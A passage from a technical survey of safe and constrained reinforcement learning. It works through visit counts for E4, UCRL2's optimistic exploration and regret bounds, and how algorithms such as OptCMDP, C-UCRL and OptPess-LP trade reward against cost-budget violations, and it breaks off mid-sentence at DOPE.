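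After moving east, the agent can use the expert's minimum distance between opposite walls to rule out a wall on the west side of the corner cell. A move west therefore succeeds at least 90% of the time. If a failed move leaves the agent in place, the worst-case cost of escaping is about 1.11. If the uncertainty set allowed for a west wall, a move west might never succeed. The worst-case cost of escaping would then be $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, twenty times the escape budget, and no escape plan would be feasible.

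Bossens and Bishop write that the agent wanders for "a few steps" before it escapes. Under their stopping rule it is one or two. If the agent first moves north, it is two moves from the nearest known cell, and another step could make that three. The worst-case total would be 4.26, above the limit of $d' - c_{\max} = 4$, so the agent has to turn back. If it first bumps into a wall, it is still in the corner and can take one more step. (The paper has the agent escape to (10,1), but that is the unknown cell. It must mean a known cell such as (9,1).)

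Exploration speeds up towards the end. Once only a few cells along the north wall are unknown, the agent only has to allow for that wall. It also has several ways back to known cells, so it can spend more of each trip wandering.

The grid's diameter is still too large to meet the lemma's conditions, however the operator divides the budget. The safe return condition requires $d'' + 2d_s + D^+ c_{\max}$ to be at most $d + \epsilon = 11$, but $D^+ c_{\max}$ alone is at least 19.

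The roughly 23 failed "stay" actions in each safe return can also make it too costly. With $d' = 5$, the unknown-state condition limits $d_s$ to about 5, so a safe return may cost at most 4. At first, all the known cells are next to a wall. Even if only one failure in four sends the agent into the wall, the return costs 5.8 on average, which is over the limit. The operator would have to find a more reliable way for the agent to hold its position.

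### Counting the visits

The roughly $9 \times 10^{31}$ visits needed to make one cell of the grid known can be broken down into the factors of the paper's formula. With $S = 100$, $A = 5$, $T = 461$, $G = 100$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, they are

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12 \times 5 \times \ln 40}_{9.2} \;\times\; \underbrace{144^2}_{2.1 \times 10^4} \;\times\; \underbrace{(100 \times 461 \times 100)^4}_{4.5 \times 10^{26}} \;\approx\; 9 \times 10^{31}.$$

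At a billion visits per second, a single cell would take about $3 \times 10^{15}$ years.

Almost all of this comes from the fourth power. The number of states contributes a factor of $10^8$, the largest possible return another $10^8$, and the horizon $4.5 \times 10^{10}$. The horizon and the largest return both grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the count grows roughly as $1/(1-\gamma)^8$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the count would be about $6 \times 10^{22}$, more than a billion times smaller, but the agent would give almost no weight to rewards more than a few dozen steps ahead.

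Greater confidence adds relatively little to the count. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0001 multiplies the count by only 2.7, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by about 28, partly because the horizon also gets longer.

The suggestion by Bossens and Bishop to start with a large $\epsilon$ has a limit, because $\epsilon$ also appears in the budgets. The planner needs $d'' - 2\epsilon \ge 0$ and the safe return needs $d_s - \epsilon \ge 0$. Together with the safe return condition, these require

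$$3\epsilon \le d - D^+ c_{\max}.$$

Even if the agent in the grid were never more than three steps from safety, so that $D^+ = 4$, $\epsilon$ could be at most 2. That would reduce the count by a factor of about 30, to $3 \times 10^{30}$.

The paper's example for Bernstein's inequality has rewards and costs of up to 100 with a variance of 1, and the reported saving is 24-fold. The printed formula mistakenly counts the accuracy requirement twice, and correcting it raises the saving to about 2,400-fold. The saving is much smaller in the grid, where rewards and costs are at most 1. If 5% of moves fail, the variance is 0.0475 and the saving is about fivefold.

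A better proof reduces the count far more than any of these settings does. E4 uses the original simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh. With the usual modern form of the lemma, keeping errors in value and cost below 1 requires the total error in the estimated next-state probabilities to be at most 0.0002. Reaching that accuracy takes about 4 billion tries of each action by the standard confidence interval, if rewards and costs are known exactly. The agent would still need more than 400 trillion steps to learn the 91 unknown cells, with at most two wandering steps per trip and 461 steps of waiting after each trip.

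### What each shortcut does to the proof

An operator running E4 therefore has to choose a much smaller threshold, such as a few hundred visits, and accept that "known" no longer carries its proven guarantee. The planner's safety margin of $2\epsilon$ may then not cover the model's errors. Bossens and Bishop list several other ways to relax their worst-case assumptions. Some preserve the safety argument, but others remove a step it depends on.

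| Shortcut | What it saves | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Larger $\epsilon$ at first | Up to about 30-fold in the grid | Holds, with less accurate results, while $3\epsilon \le d - D^+c_{\max}$ |
| Bernstein's inequality | About fivefold in the grid | Holds if the operator knows a limit on the variance |
| One sample for each reward and cost | Leaves only transitions to estimate | Holds only if they never vary, unlike in the grid, where a failed move can hit a wall |
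| Stopping before every state is known | Visits to the remaining states | Holds if the exploitation policy is provably good enough |
| The real discount factor in the budget conditions, instead of 1 | Raises $d''$ from 12 to about 15 in the first example | Holds |
| $G$ estimated from observed returns | 625-fold if $G$ is five times smaller | Breaks if a rare, expensive path is missing from the data |
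| Estimated costs instead of $c_{\max}$ in the escape plan | More wandering per trip | Breaks if a true cost is above its estimate plus the margin |
| Skipping the safe return after a cheap trip | 196 steps per trip in the first example | Breaks unless the agent can bound the cost of its next trip |

Using the real discount factor gives a larger $d''$ because a high-cost path must also be long, so the costs after the agent reaches the unknown state count for less when discounted back to the start of the path. This change takes some extra calculation but adds no risk, so it is sensible to make first.

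Estimating $G$ from early trips is risky. The simulation lemma uses $G$ to limit how much rare transitions can add to the total, but an accident that happens once in 10,000 trips will probably not appear in the first thousand. An estimate based on those trips would therefore leave out the cost $G$ is meant to cover.

### Signs of a bad setting

**No feasible escape plan.** If the solver can't find an escape policy within $d'$, the agent should not enter the unknown state. To find the cause, the operator can solve the problem again with the most likely transition model instead of the worst-case one. If a plan now exists, the uncertainty set is too wide, as in the grid corner with a possible west wall. More expert knowledge or more data can narrow it. If there is still no plan, either the way back is too long or the agent has used too much of its budget on the way out.

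The four conditions guarantee only one step of wandering per trip, so an agent can satisfy them all and learn almost nothing. In the first example, an agent with the smallest escape budget of 4 wanders for one step, escapes in three and waits for 196. Lowering $d''$ from 12 to 8 raises the smallest escape budget to 8, which allows five steps of wandering. But it also lowers the planner's budget in known states from 10 to 6, which may be too small for the agent to reach the unknown states.

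**An agent that never leaves its safe return.** The waiting time grows quickly with the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 1$, each return takes 6,908 steps, so a short test run may end before the agent explores a second time. The agent can also get stuck if waiting is the only policy within the planner's budget. In both cases the cost record looks excellent because waiting incurs almost no cost, so the operator should also log how many new tries in unknown states each trip adds.

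## How UCRL2 explores by optimism, and what happens when costs are added

An E4 agent spends most of its steps travelling to unknown states, escaping from them and waiting. A UCRL2 agent has no such cycle. It plans for the most favourable model that its data allow, and following that plan also takes it to whatever it has not tried enough. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, designed the algorithm for an agent that earns rewards between 0 and 1 in one long run, without discounting or resets. They measured its regret after $T$ steps,

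$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $\rho^*$ is the best long-run average reward and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. ($T$ now counts all the agent's steps. For E3 and E4 it was the planning horizon.) Like E3, UCRL2 ignores costs.

### Planning with the most favourable model

The agent works in phases, which Jaksch and colleagues call episodes, although its state is not reset between them. At the start of each phase, at step $t$, the agent does the following:

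1. It computes the average reward $\hat r(s,a)$ and the next-state frequencies $\hat P(\cdot|s,a)$ from its $N(s,a)$ earlier tries of each action in each state.
2. It forms the set of all models whose rewards and transitions satisfy

$$|r - \hat r| \le \sqrt{\frac{7\ln(2SAt/\delta)}{2N}}, \qquad \|P - \hat P\|_1 \le \sqrt{\frac{14\,S\ln(2At/\delta)}{N}}.$$

3. It searches this set for the model and policy that together give the highest average reward.
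4. It follows that policy until it has tried some action in some state as often during this phase as in all earlier phases combined. Then it plans again.

These sets are wide at first. With ten states, ten actions and $\delta = 0.05$, an agent that spread its steps evenly over the state-action pairs would need about 60,000 steps before its transition sets excluded any distribution.

Step 3 looks difficult, because the set contains infinitely many models. Jaksch and colleagues solve it with extended value iteration, which treats the choice of model as part of the choice of action. Starting from $u_0(s) = 0$, it repeats

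$$u_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \Big\{ \tilde r(s,a) + \max_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,u_i(s') \Big\},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the highest plausible reward and $P$ ranges over the plausible transition probabilities. The inner maximum is easy to find. The planner moves as much probability as it can to the next state with the highest value and takes it from those with the lowest. For example, suppose three next states have values 10, 6 and 0 and estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the set has radius 0.4. The planner can move 0.2 of probability, so it uses 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the expected value rises from 6.8 to 8.8. Each sweep over all states and actions takes on the order of $S^2A$ operations. The planner stops when every state's value grows by nearly the same amount per sweep, to within $1/\sqrt t$.

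The doubling rule in step 4 keeps the number of plans small. With ten states and ten actions, the agent plans at most about 1,630 times in its first million steps. Frequent replanning would also reduce the total reward, because a new policy may send the agent to a different part of the state space, and the agent loses reward on the way.

### Exploring without an exploration policy

An action the agent has rarely tried has wide confidence intervals, so the optimistic model gives it a high reward and a good chance of leading to valuable states. If the action is that good, the agent earns the reward it planned for. If not, the agent collects data where its model was wrong, the intervals shrink, and a later plan drops the action. Extended value iteration passes these optimistic values back to earlier states, so the agent will cross several unrewarding states to reach one it knows little about.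 R-MAX works on the same principle, but it treats each action as either unknown or fully known, while UCRL2 adjusts its optimism with every new phase.

A UCRL2 agent can keep exploring where an E3 or R-MAX agent would give up. In the earlier example, a robot can earn 0.2 per step by waiting, or it can push a stiff door. If the door is stiff enough, an E3 or R-MAX agent eventually stops pushing, because discounting makes a distant reward nearly worthless. UCRL2 uses average reward, so any finite delay is worth accepting for a room that might give 1 per step forever. If the door is permanently locked, the confidence set still always includes some chance that it opens, so the agent keeps going back to push and loses reward on a roughly fixed share of its steps. UCRL2's guarantee excludes this case by assuming a finite diameter $D$.

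### How much reward the agent loses

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 after any number of steps $T > 1$ is at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

The proof compares the reward the agent's plan predicts with the reward the agent receives. As long as the true model is in the confidence set, the optimistic plan predicts an average reward of at least $\rho^*$, apart from a small planning error. The agent's regret in a phase is therefore at most the amount by which the plan overestimates the reward of its own policy.

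This overestimate comes mostly from errors in the transition probabilities. Their effect depends on how much the values $u_i$ differ between states. The difference is at most $D$, because the agent could travel from a worse state to a better one in at most $D$ steps on average, losing at most 1 in reward per step. Trying an action that has been tried $N$ times before therefore adds about $D\sqrt{S/N}$ to the regret. Over all tries, the $1/\sqrt N$ terms sum to at most about $2.4\sqrt{SAT}$, and multiplying by $D\sqrt S$ gives the order of the bound.

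With ten states, ten actions, $D = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound exceeds $T$ for about the first 12 billion steps. It guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step only after about 1.4 trillion steps.

UCRL2's bound is still better than those for E3 and R-MAX. Jaksch and colleagues calculate that the earlier results translate into a regret of order $T^{2/3}$ at best. Ignoring all other factors, that is 10,000 at a million steps, compared with 1,000 for UCRL2. E3 and R-MAX also take the best policy's mixing time as an input, or have to guess it, while UCRL2 needs only the lists of states and actions and a value for $\delta$.

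Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, provided that $S$ and $A$ are at least 10 and $D$ and $T are large enough. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the upper and lower bounds grow with $T$ and $A$ in the same way but differ by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, which is about 14 in the example.

*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) closed this gap. The leading term of its regret bound is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)SAT}$, which matches the best known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The span $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$ is the largest advantage, in total reward, of starting in one state rather than another. It is never more than $D$ and can be far smaller. A remote corner that takes 1,000 steps to reach but only one to leave, for example,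 makes $D$ large without making the starting state matter much. An algorithm from 2019 had achieved the same rate, but it needed the span as an input and required solving optimisation problems for which no efficient method was available. Boone and Zhang's agent estimates from its data how much the values of states can differ, and uses that estimate to restrict extended value iteration.

The improvement is mainly theoretical, because the improved bound has a second term of order $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)S^{5/2}A^{3/2}T^{9/20}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this term exceeds the first until about $10^{73}$ steps in the example with a span of 20, and until about $10^{18}$ steps even with two states, two actions and a span of 1.

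### Being optimistic about reward alone

An agent that ignores its cost budget when it plans can keep exceeding that budget indefinitely. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, by Singh, Gupta and Shroff, gives an example with two states. Each step in state 2 gives a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, while state 1 has no reward or cost. From state 1, one action leads to state 2 with an unknown probability $\theta$ above 0.5, and the other does so with probability 0.5. From state 2, the agent returns to state 1 with probability 0.5 whichever action it takes.

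A UCRL2 agent soon learns to prefer the first action because it leads to the reward more often. It then spends a fraction $2\theta/(1+2\theta)$ of its time in state 2. With $\theta = 0.9$ this fraction is 0.643, so the agent exceeds a budget of 0.55 by 0.093 per step. More data only strengthens its preference for the first action. It could stay within budget by taking that action on about 28% of its visits to state 1, but the planner has to include the budget to find this policy.

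### OptCMDP plans optimistically for cost too

OptCMDP, by Efroni and colleagues, adds the budget to UCRL2's planning method, for an agent that restarts after every $H$ steps. Before each episode, the agent computes an upper confidence bound $\tilde r$ on each reward, a lower confidence bound $\tilde c$ on each cost, and an interval of half-width $\beta$ around each estimated transition probability $\hat P$. It then looks for the policy and transition model that together give the most reward within the budget.

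The usual linear program can't do this directly, because it would have to multiply the unknown shares of time by unknown transition probabilities. Efroni and colleagues avoid this with a larger set of variables. Let $z_h(s,a,s')$ be the probability that at step $h$ the agent is in $s$, takes $a$ and moves to $s'$. The extended linear program is

$$\max_{z \ge 0} \sum_{h,s,a,s'} \tilde r_h(s,a)\,z_h(s,a,s') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{h,s,a,s'} \tilde c_h(s,a)\,z_h(s,a,s') \le d,$$

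$$(\hat P - \beta)\sum_{y} z_h(s,a,y) \;\le\; z_h(s,a,s') \;\le\; (\hat P + \beta)\sum_{y} z_h(s,a,y),$$

together with the usual conditions that the agent starts in the right state and enters each state as often as it leaves it. The second line keeps every transition probability inside its interval. Dividing the $z$ for each action by the total for its state gives the policy, as before.

This program always has a solution when the true model lies in the confidence set. The best policy within the budget, paired with the true transition probabilities, satisfies the constraint because its true cost is at most $d$ and the program uses costs no higher than the true ones. The reward the program finds is then at least as high as the true optimum. Planning with the plain estimates has no such guarantee. Singh and colleagues note that the estimated problem may have no solution for long periods, which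 is why an earlier method from 1991 had to force the agent to explore at random.

But the policy that OptCMDP chooses meets the budget only in the optimistic model. In the earlier example, where the chance of landing in a state that costs 1 may be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, the planner can use 0.1. If the true chance is 0.3, the agent incurs three times the planned cost.

### How far over budget the optimist goes

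The two-action problem, with its budget of 0.3 per step, has no transitions to learn, so it isolates the error in the cost. Suppose the agent knows everything except the cost of A, and the observed mean cost equals the true one, 0.4. The optimist plays A with probability 0.3 divided by the lower confidence bound, or always if that bound is below 0.3. With the 95% Hoeffding intervals used earlier, this gives:

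| Tries of A | Radius | Lower bound on cost of A | Probability of A | True cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.264 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.357 | 0.840 | 0.336 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.386 | 0.776 | 0.311 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.399 | 0.753 | 0.301 |

After 100 tries, the agent always plays A and overspends by a third of its budget. After 10,000 tries, it still overspends by about 0.011 per step and earns 0.821 per step, compared with 0.8 for the best policy within the budget. With more tries, its policy gets closer to that best policy, but it never stops overspending.

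Once the lower bound is above 0.3, the agent budgets for A at that bound but incurs a cost of 0.4, so each play of A overspends by exactly the radius. Adding up the radii gives a total overspend of about 253 after 10,000 plays of A and about 2,700 after a million. A hundred times as many plays makes the total about ten times as large, so it grows roughly as the square root of the number of plays.

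OptCMDP's intervals are wider than these because they must hold for all states, actions and episodes at once. If each episode is a single step and $K$ is 10,000, the agent tries A about 3,080 times before it first plays B. By then it has overspent by about 308.

The general proof follows the same argument. The policy's optimistic cost is within the budget, so the overspending in an episode is at most the policy's true cost minus its optimistic cost. That difference depends on the widths of the intervals along the agent's path, and the widths shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of tries $n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, both the regret and the positive violation are therefore of order $\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}H^4K}$. This result requires only that some policy meets the budget, so the agent needs neither a safe baseline policy nor slack.

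The extended program has about $S^2AH$ variables. With two actions and ten steps, it has 2,000 variables for ten states and 20 million for a thousand, and the agent must solve it before every episode. Efroni and colleagues' second algorithm, OptCMDP-bonus, needs only 20,000 variables in the larger problem. It plans with the estimated transition probabilities and makes up for their errors by adding a larger bonus to the rewards and subtracting a larger one from the costs.

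The bound for OptCMDP-bonus has the same main term as OptCMDP's, but a much larger additional constant term. In the earlier problem with ten states, two actions and ten steps, the constant is about 48,000 for OptCMDP and 4 billion for OptCMDP-bonus, ignoring hidden factors. The larger constant exceeds the $\sqrt K$ term for about the first 800 billion episodes. The large bonuses cause this because they can push a policy's estimated cost far below zero, and Efroni and colleagues found no simple way to prevent that within a linear program.

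### Replacing the linear program with a changing penalty

Efroni and colleagues' other two algorithms adjust a penalty $\lambda$ between episodes instead of solving a constrained problem. They do this as in the two-action problem, but use an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost. OptDual-CMDP computes the best policy for each new penalty. OptPrimalDual-CMDP only evaluates its current policy and shifts some probability towards the better actions, which takes much less computation.

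Their bounds are also of order $\sqrt K$, but they limit only the signed sums. Both algorithms also require slack, and their bounds depend on the reward that a policy with slack gives up, divided by its slack. Always playing B gives up 0.6 per step for a slack of 0.3, so this ratio is 2. Efroni and colleagues did not think a more careful proof would limit positive violation, because the optimisation methods behind both algorithms converge only on average. They left open whether a penalty method could limit it.

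*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds of order $K^{0.93}$ on both positive regret and positive violation over $K$ episodes. The algorithm adds a small reward for randomness in the policy and shrinks $\lambda$ slightly at each update, which damps the swings between overspending and underspending. Halving the bound on average violation per episode takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

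Their simulations suggest that the older methods' weakness matters in practice. They generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which high rewards tended to come with constraint violations. OptPrimalDual-CMDP kept swinging above and below the limit for as long as the test ran, although its signed totals looked good. Changing the step size made the swings faster or slower but no smaller. The new algorithm settled down, but its settings were chosen by experiment because those from the theorem would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit. The results come from a single small problem, averaged over five runs, but the older algorithm should have been able to solve it easily.

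*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) lowered both bounds to order $\sqrt K$ later that year, the rate OptCMDP achieves with linear programming. Its algorithm sets the penalty to zero when the optimistic cost estimate is within budget and to $(H+1)/\rho$ otherwise, where $\rho$ is the slack of the safest policy.

The two-action problem shows why this works. With ten steps per episode, the budget is 3, the safest policy always plays B, and the penalty is $11/3$ per unit of overspending. Always playing A earns 10 and overspends by 1, so it scores 6.3 after the penalty. The best policy within the budget scores 8, and no other policy scores more. Every episode therefore scores at most 8, so no episode can make up for another's shortfall. If a learner's total shortfall grows as $\sqrt K$, its positive violation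 can grow no faster than that order. Because the penalty can jump from one episode to the next, Stradi and colleagues build on an algorithm designed for rewards that change arbitrarily.

The operator has to supply $\rho$, which OptCMDP doesn't need. If the supplied value is too high, the penalty may be too weak to keep the agent within budget. The agent still exceeds the budget early on, because the penalty stays at zero until even the optimistic cost estimate is over budget. FlexDOME, discussed earlier, reduces the total violation further but has higher regret.

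### Learning in one long run

Singh, Gupta and Shroff's algorithm, UCRL-CMDP, is for an agent that never restarts. It assumes the agent knows the reward and cost of every action and has to learn only the transition probabilities. The agent divides its $T$ steps into phases of about $T^{1/3}$ steps, so a million steps make 10,000 phases of 100. In each phase it follows the policy with the highest average reward that meets the budget under some plausible transition model. If no plausible model allows such a policy, the agent follows a policy fixed in advance.

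The expected regret and the expected signed violation are both of order $T^{2/3}$, whereas UCRL2's regret is of order $\sqrt T$. The length of the phases explains the difference. Longer phases reduce the loss incurred after each change of policy, while the agent settles into the new policy's long-run behaviour, but they also make the agent act on old data for longer. Phases of $T^{1/3}$ steps balance the two effects.

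Without resets, an agent can also end up in a part of the environment where its long-run cost differs from what it planned. Singh and colleagues rule this out with the unichain assumption described earlier. Their bound is proportional to $T_M$, the longest expected time to get from one state to another under any policy. $T_M$ can be much larger than the diameter, which uses the best policy for each pair of states.

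The theorem guarantees nothing in the paper's own simulation, where the goal is to save a wireless transmitter's power while keeping its average queue below 4.5 packets. A transmitter that hardly ever sends anything can take arbitrarily long to empty its queue, so $T_M$ has no upper limit. UCRL-CMDP still kept both regret and excess queue length low over 100 runs, while an older algorithm that adjusts a penalty let the queue grow far beyond its limit.

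Singh and colleagues also prove a limit on what any algorithm can achieve. For every algorithm there is a problem where

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] + \lambda^*\,\mathbb{E}[\text{signed violation}] \ge 0.015\sqrt{DSAT},$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the correct weight on cost, which is 2 in the two-action problem. An agent can therefore reduce one of the two only by accepting more of the other, once it reaches this limit. The bounds for UCRL-CMDP are still well above it, since they grow as $T^{2/3}$ rather than $\sqrt T$.

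The operator can choose how much reward to give up for less overspending by planning with a budget slightly below the real one. In the two-action problem, lowering the budget by 0.01 reduces cost by 0.01 per step and reward by 0.02. Over a million steps, that offsets 10,000 of overspending but loses 20,000 of reward. The saving builds up evenly over the run, whereas an optimistic agent does most of its overspending near the start, when its confidence intervals are much wider than any such margin.

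## Keeping every UCRL policy within budget

A fixed cut in the budget is too small at the start of learning and larger than necessary later. The agent can instead use a margin that shrinks with its confidence intervals, by planning with the highest cost consistent with the data rather than the lowest. It still plans with the highest reward consistent with the data, so it keeps looking for better actions. The plan can include an untried action because its reward might be high, but only as often as the budget would allow if its cost were also as high as possible.

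### The cautious side of the two-action problem

In the two-action problem, action A earns 1 and costs 0.4 on average, action B earns 0.2, and the budget is 0.3 per step. Suppose the agent knows that B costs nothing and that no step costs more than 1. It then plays A with probability 0.3 divided by the upper confidence bound on A's cost. With the same 95% Hoeffding intervals as for the optimist, and an observed mean equal to the true one, this gives:

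| Tries of A | Upper bound on cost of A | Probability of A | True cost per step | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.440 |
| 100 | 0.536 | 0.560 | 0.224 | 0.648 |
| 1,000 | 0.443 | 0.677 | 0.271 | 0.742 |
| 10,000 | 0.414 | 0.725 | 0.290 | 0.780 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.401 | 0.747 | 0.299 | 0.798 |

The agent stays within the budget throughout, but for each play of A it loses reward equal to twice the radius of the interval, compared with the best policy. The total loss is about 540 after 10,000 plays and 5,400 after a million. The same estimation errors made the optimist overspend by about 253 and 2,700. The lost reward is about twice the overspending because each unit of budget is worth two units of reward in this problem.

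The agent can still overspend if the true cost lies above its interval. If each try of A costs either 0 or 1, this happens after 100 tries when 26 or fewer of them cost 1, which has a probability of about 0.24%. If 25 tries cost 1, the upper bound is 0.386, so the agent plays A with probability 0.78 and overspends only slightly, at an average of 0.311 per step. With the wider interval that Zheng and Ratliff use for repeated checks, the probability of playing A is only about 0.4 after 100 tries and 0.68 after 10,000.

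Slack pays for this exploration. If B cost $c_0$ per step and the upper bound on A's cost were $u$, the agent could play A with probability

$$\frac{d - c_0}{u - c_0}.$$

With $c_0 = 0$ and $u = 1$, the agent tries A about once every 3.3 steps at the start. With $c_0 = 0.29$, it tries A once every 71 steps, and with $c_0 = 0.3$ it never tries A.

Pessimism about cost also makes it harder to stay optimistic about reward. The best policy plays A with probability 0.75, but the cautious plan rules this policy out, so the plan's reward may be below the true optimum. The agent can correct for this by adding a bonus to its estimate of A's reward. If $r$ is the radius of the interval, a bonus of exactly $2r$ per play raises the plan's reward to 0.8. The factor of 2 is the reward that always playing B gives up, 0.6, divided by its slack, 0.3. An agent usually doesn't know how much reward its safe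 policy gives up, so the algorithms for episodes of $H$ steps use the largest possible value, $H$. Their bonuses and regret bounds therefore contain the factor $H/(d-c_0)$.

### C-UCRL, for an agent that knows the transitions

Zheng and Ratliff built C-UCRL on this principle in 2020. It is for an agent that acts in one long run and knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards or costs. They give the example of a rover on Mars that knows how it moves but not which places are hazardous. In its $k$-th episode, the agent does the following:

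1. It runs a safe baseline policy for $h$ steps.
2. It computes an upper bound on every reward and every cost. Each bound is the observed average plus $\sqrt{\ln(6.6\,SAt^3/\delta)/(2N)}$, capped at 1, where $t$ is the current step and $N$ the number of tries.
3. It solves the ordinary linear program for a CMDP with these bounds in place of the true values.
4. It runs the resulting policy for $(k-1)h$ steps.

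The episodes get longer, so the baseline takes up a shrinking share of the agent's steps. With $h = 100$, a million steps contain about 141 episodes, and the baseline accounts for 1.4% of the steps.

The safety proof takes two lines. Let $y_k(s,a)$ be the shares of time in the solution of the linear program, $c$ the true mean costs and $\tilde c_k$ their upper bounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every true cost is below its upper bound in every episode, and then

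$$C(\pi_k) = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,y_k(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_{s,a} \tilde c_k(s,a)\,y_k(s,a) \;\le\; d.$$

The last inequality is the budget constraint of the linear program. The equality on the left requires known transitions, because otherwise the planned shares may differ from the time the agent spends in each state. The proof covers only the long-run average cost of each policy. After switching policies, the agent may exceed this average until it settles into the new policy.

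The baseline must stay within the budget but also try every action in every state from time to time, including the expensive ones, and these two demands can conflict. The agent also has to run the baseline for a while before the linear program has any solution. Suppose the agent in the two-action problem knows neither cost, and its baseline plays A and B equally often, as in Zheng and Ratliff's two-action test. With $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound on B's cost falls below 0.3 after about 250 steps, so that always playing B meets the constraint. Zheng and Ratliff suggest waiting until the baseline itself meets the constraint, which takes about 2,950 steps. They write that the program will then have a solution in every later episode, but an estimated cost can rise again, so an implementation should return to the baseline whenever the solver finds no solution.

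C-UCRL's regret is of order $T^{3/4}$ after $T$ steps, ignoring logarithms. By episode $k$, the baseline runs have tried every action a number of times proportional to $k$, so the intervals have shrunk as $1/\sqrt k$. Episode $k$ lasts $kh$ steps, so its loss grows as $\sqrt k$. The total over $K$ episodes is of order $K^{3/2}$, which is $T^{3/4}$ because $T$ grows as $K^2$. At a million steps, $T^{3/4}$ is about 31,600, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$. The proof doesn't use the data that the agent collects while it follows its own policies, so the real loss may grow more slowly. In the two-action problem, most tries of A come from those policies.

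The inequality in the regret theorem's condition on $\delta$ seems to be reversed. The proof requires baseline runs long enough to visit every state and action at least half as often as expected. In the two-action problem, with an equal mixture as the baseline and a million steps in total, $h$ would have to be about 3,900.

C-UCRL stayed within the budget and converged to the best randomised policy in the three-state test described earlier. Penalised UCRL2 had overspent in that test at $\lambda = 1.9$ and frozen at $\lambda = 2.1$. C-UCRL's baseline policy stayed put with probability 0.8 and moved with probability 0.2, and $\delta$ was 0.1.

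Zheng and Ratliff also tested both algorithms on a grid with two routes to a destination, one of them through steep terrain. The best policy uses both routes. C-UCRL learned this, while the penalised agent always ended up using only one. On a larger grid, a high enough penalty kept the penalised agent within the budget, but its regret was much larger than C-UCRL's. These tests are small, and in all of them the agent knew the exact transition probabilities.

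Zheng and Ratliff left unknown transitions to future work. In one long run, it is hard to know how much an error in the transition probabilities can matter. Suppose the estimates for each action are off by 0.001 in total, which shifts at most 0.0005 of probability from low-cost next states to high-cost ones. In a ten-step episode, each shift adds at most 0.005 to the expected cost, so all ten add at most 0.05. In a long run, the effect depends on how much more cost the agent incurs after landing in a bad state than in a good one, which can be as large as $T_M$, the longest expected travel time between two states under any policy. If $T_M$ is 1,000, the average cost per step may be wrong by up to 0.5. A cautious agent therefore needs an upper bound on $T_M$ before it can choose its margin. UCRL-CMDP, which learns the transitions in one long run, limits only the signed violation.

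### OptPess-LP adds a margin for unknown transitions

OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues, learns rewards, costs and transitions, in episodes of $H$ steps. It plans with the estimated transition probabilities and makes up for their errors by raising the costs:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) + (1 + HS)\,\beta(s,a), \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(16\,S^2AHK/\delta)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

One $\beta$ covers the error in the cost itself. The remaining $HS\beta$ covers the error in the transitions, since each of the $S$ next-state probabilities may be off by $\beta$ and the cost of the remaining steps is at most $H$. Half of $HS\beta$ would be enough for safety, because probability added to one state must come from another.

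With these raised costs, the estimated cost of any policy is at least its true cost, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all policies and episodes at once. The agent can therefore use any policy with an estimated cost of at most $d$. At first there may be none, so the agent follows the safe baseline until its estimated cost falls below $(d+c_0)/2$, halfway between its true cost and the budget. After that, the agent solves a linear program with on the order of $SAH$ variables before each episode. Its regret is of order

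$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

plus a term that doesn't grow with the number of episodes $K$ except through logarithms.

The margin is so large that the agent may follow the baseline almost indefinitely. In the earlier problem with ten states, two actions and ten steps, suppose that $d = 3$, $c_0 = 2$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the agent has a billion episodes. The agent can leave the baseline only when the margins for the ten steps add up to 0.5 or less, an average of 0.05 per step. This takes about 140 million visits to each state-action pair on the baseline's path, counted separately for each step of the episode. The reward bonus is even larger, because Liu and colleagues multiply $\beta$ by $1 + SH + 4H(1+SH)/(d-c_0)$, which is 4,141 in this problem, although the reward for a step is at most 1.

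Their other algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs to know the cost $c_0$ of some safe policy but not the policy itself, and it limits only the signed violation. It plans with the lowest plausible costs but subtracts from the budget a margin that shrinks at about the same rate as the estimation errors. The agent later makes up for its early overspending by spending below the real budget. The algorithm computes each new plan by dynamic programming with a penalty $\lambda$ on cost, which takes less computation than solving a linear program.

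The margin again starts out far too large for practical use. In the ten-state problem, it exceeds the budget of 3 for about the first two billion episodes, so no policy can meet the tightened budget and $\lambda$ rises after every episode.

### DOPE leaves the baseline sooner

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, reduced the margin by measuring the uncertainty of each next state separately. The name stands for Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration. The algorithm raises the costs to

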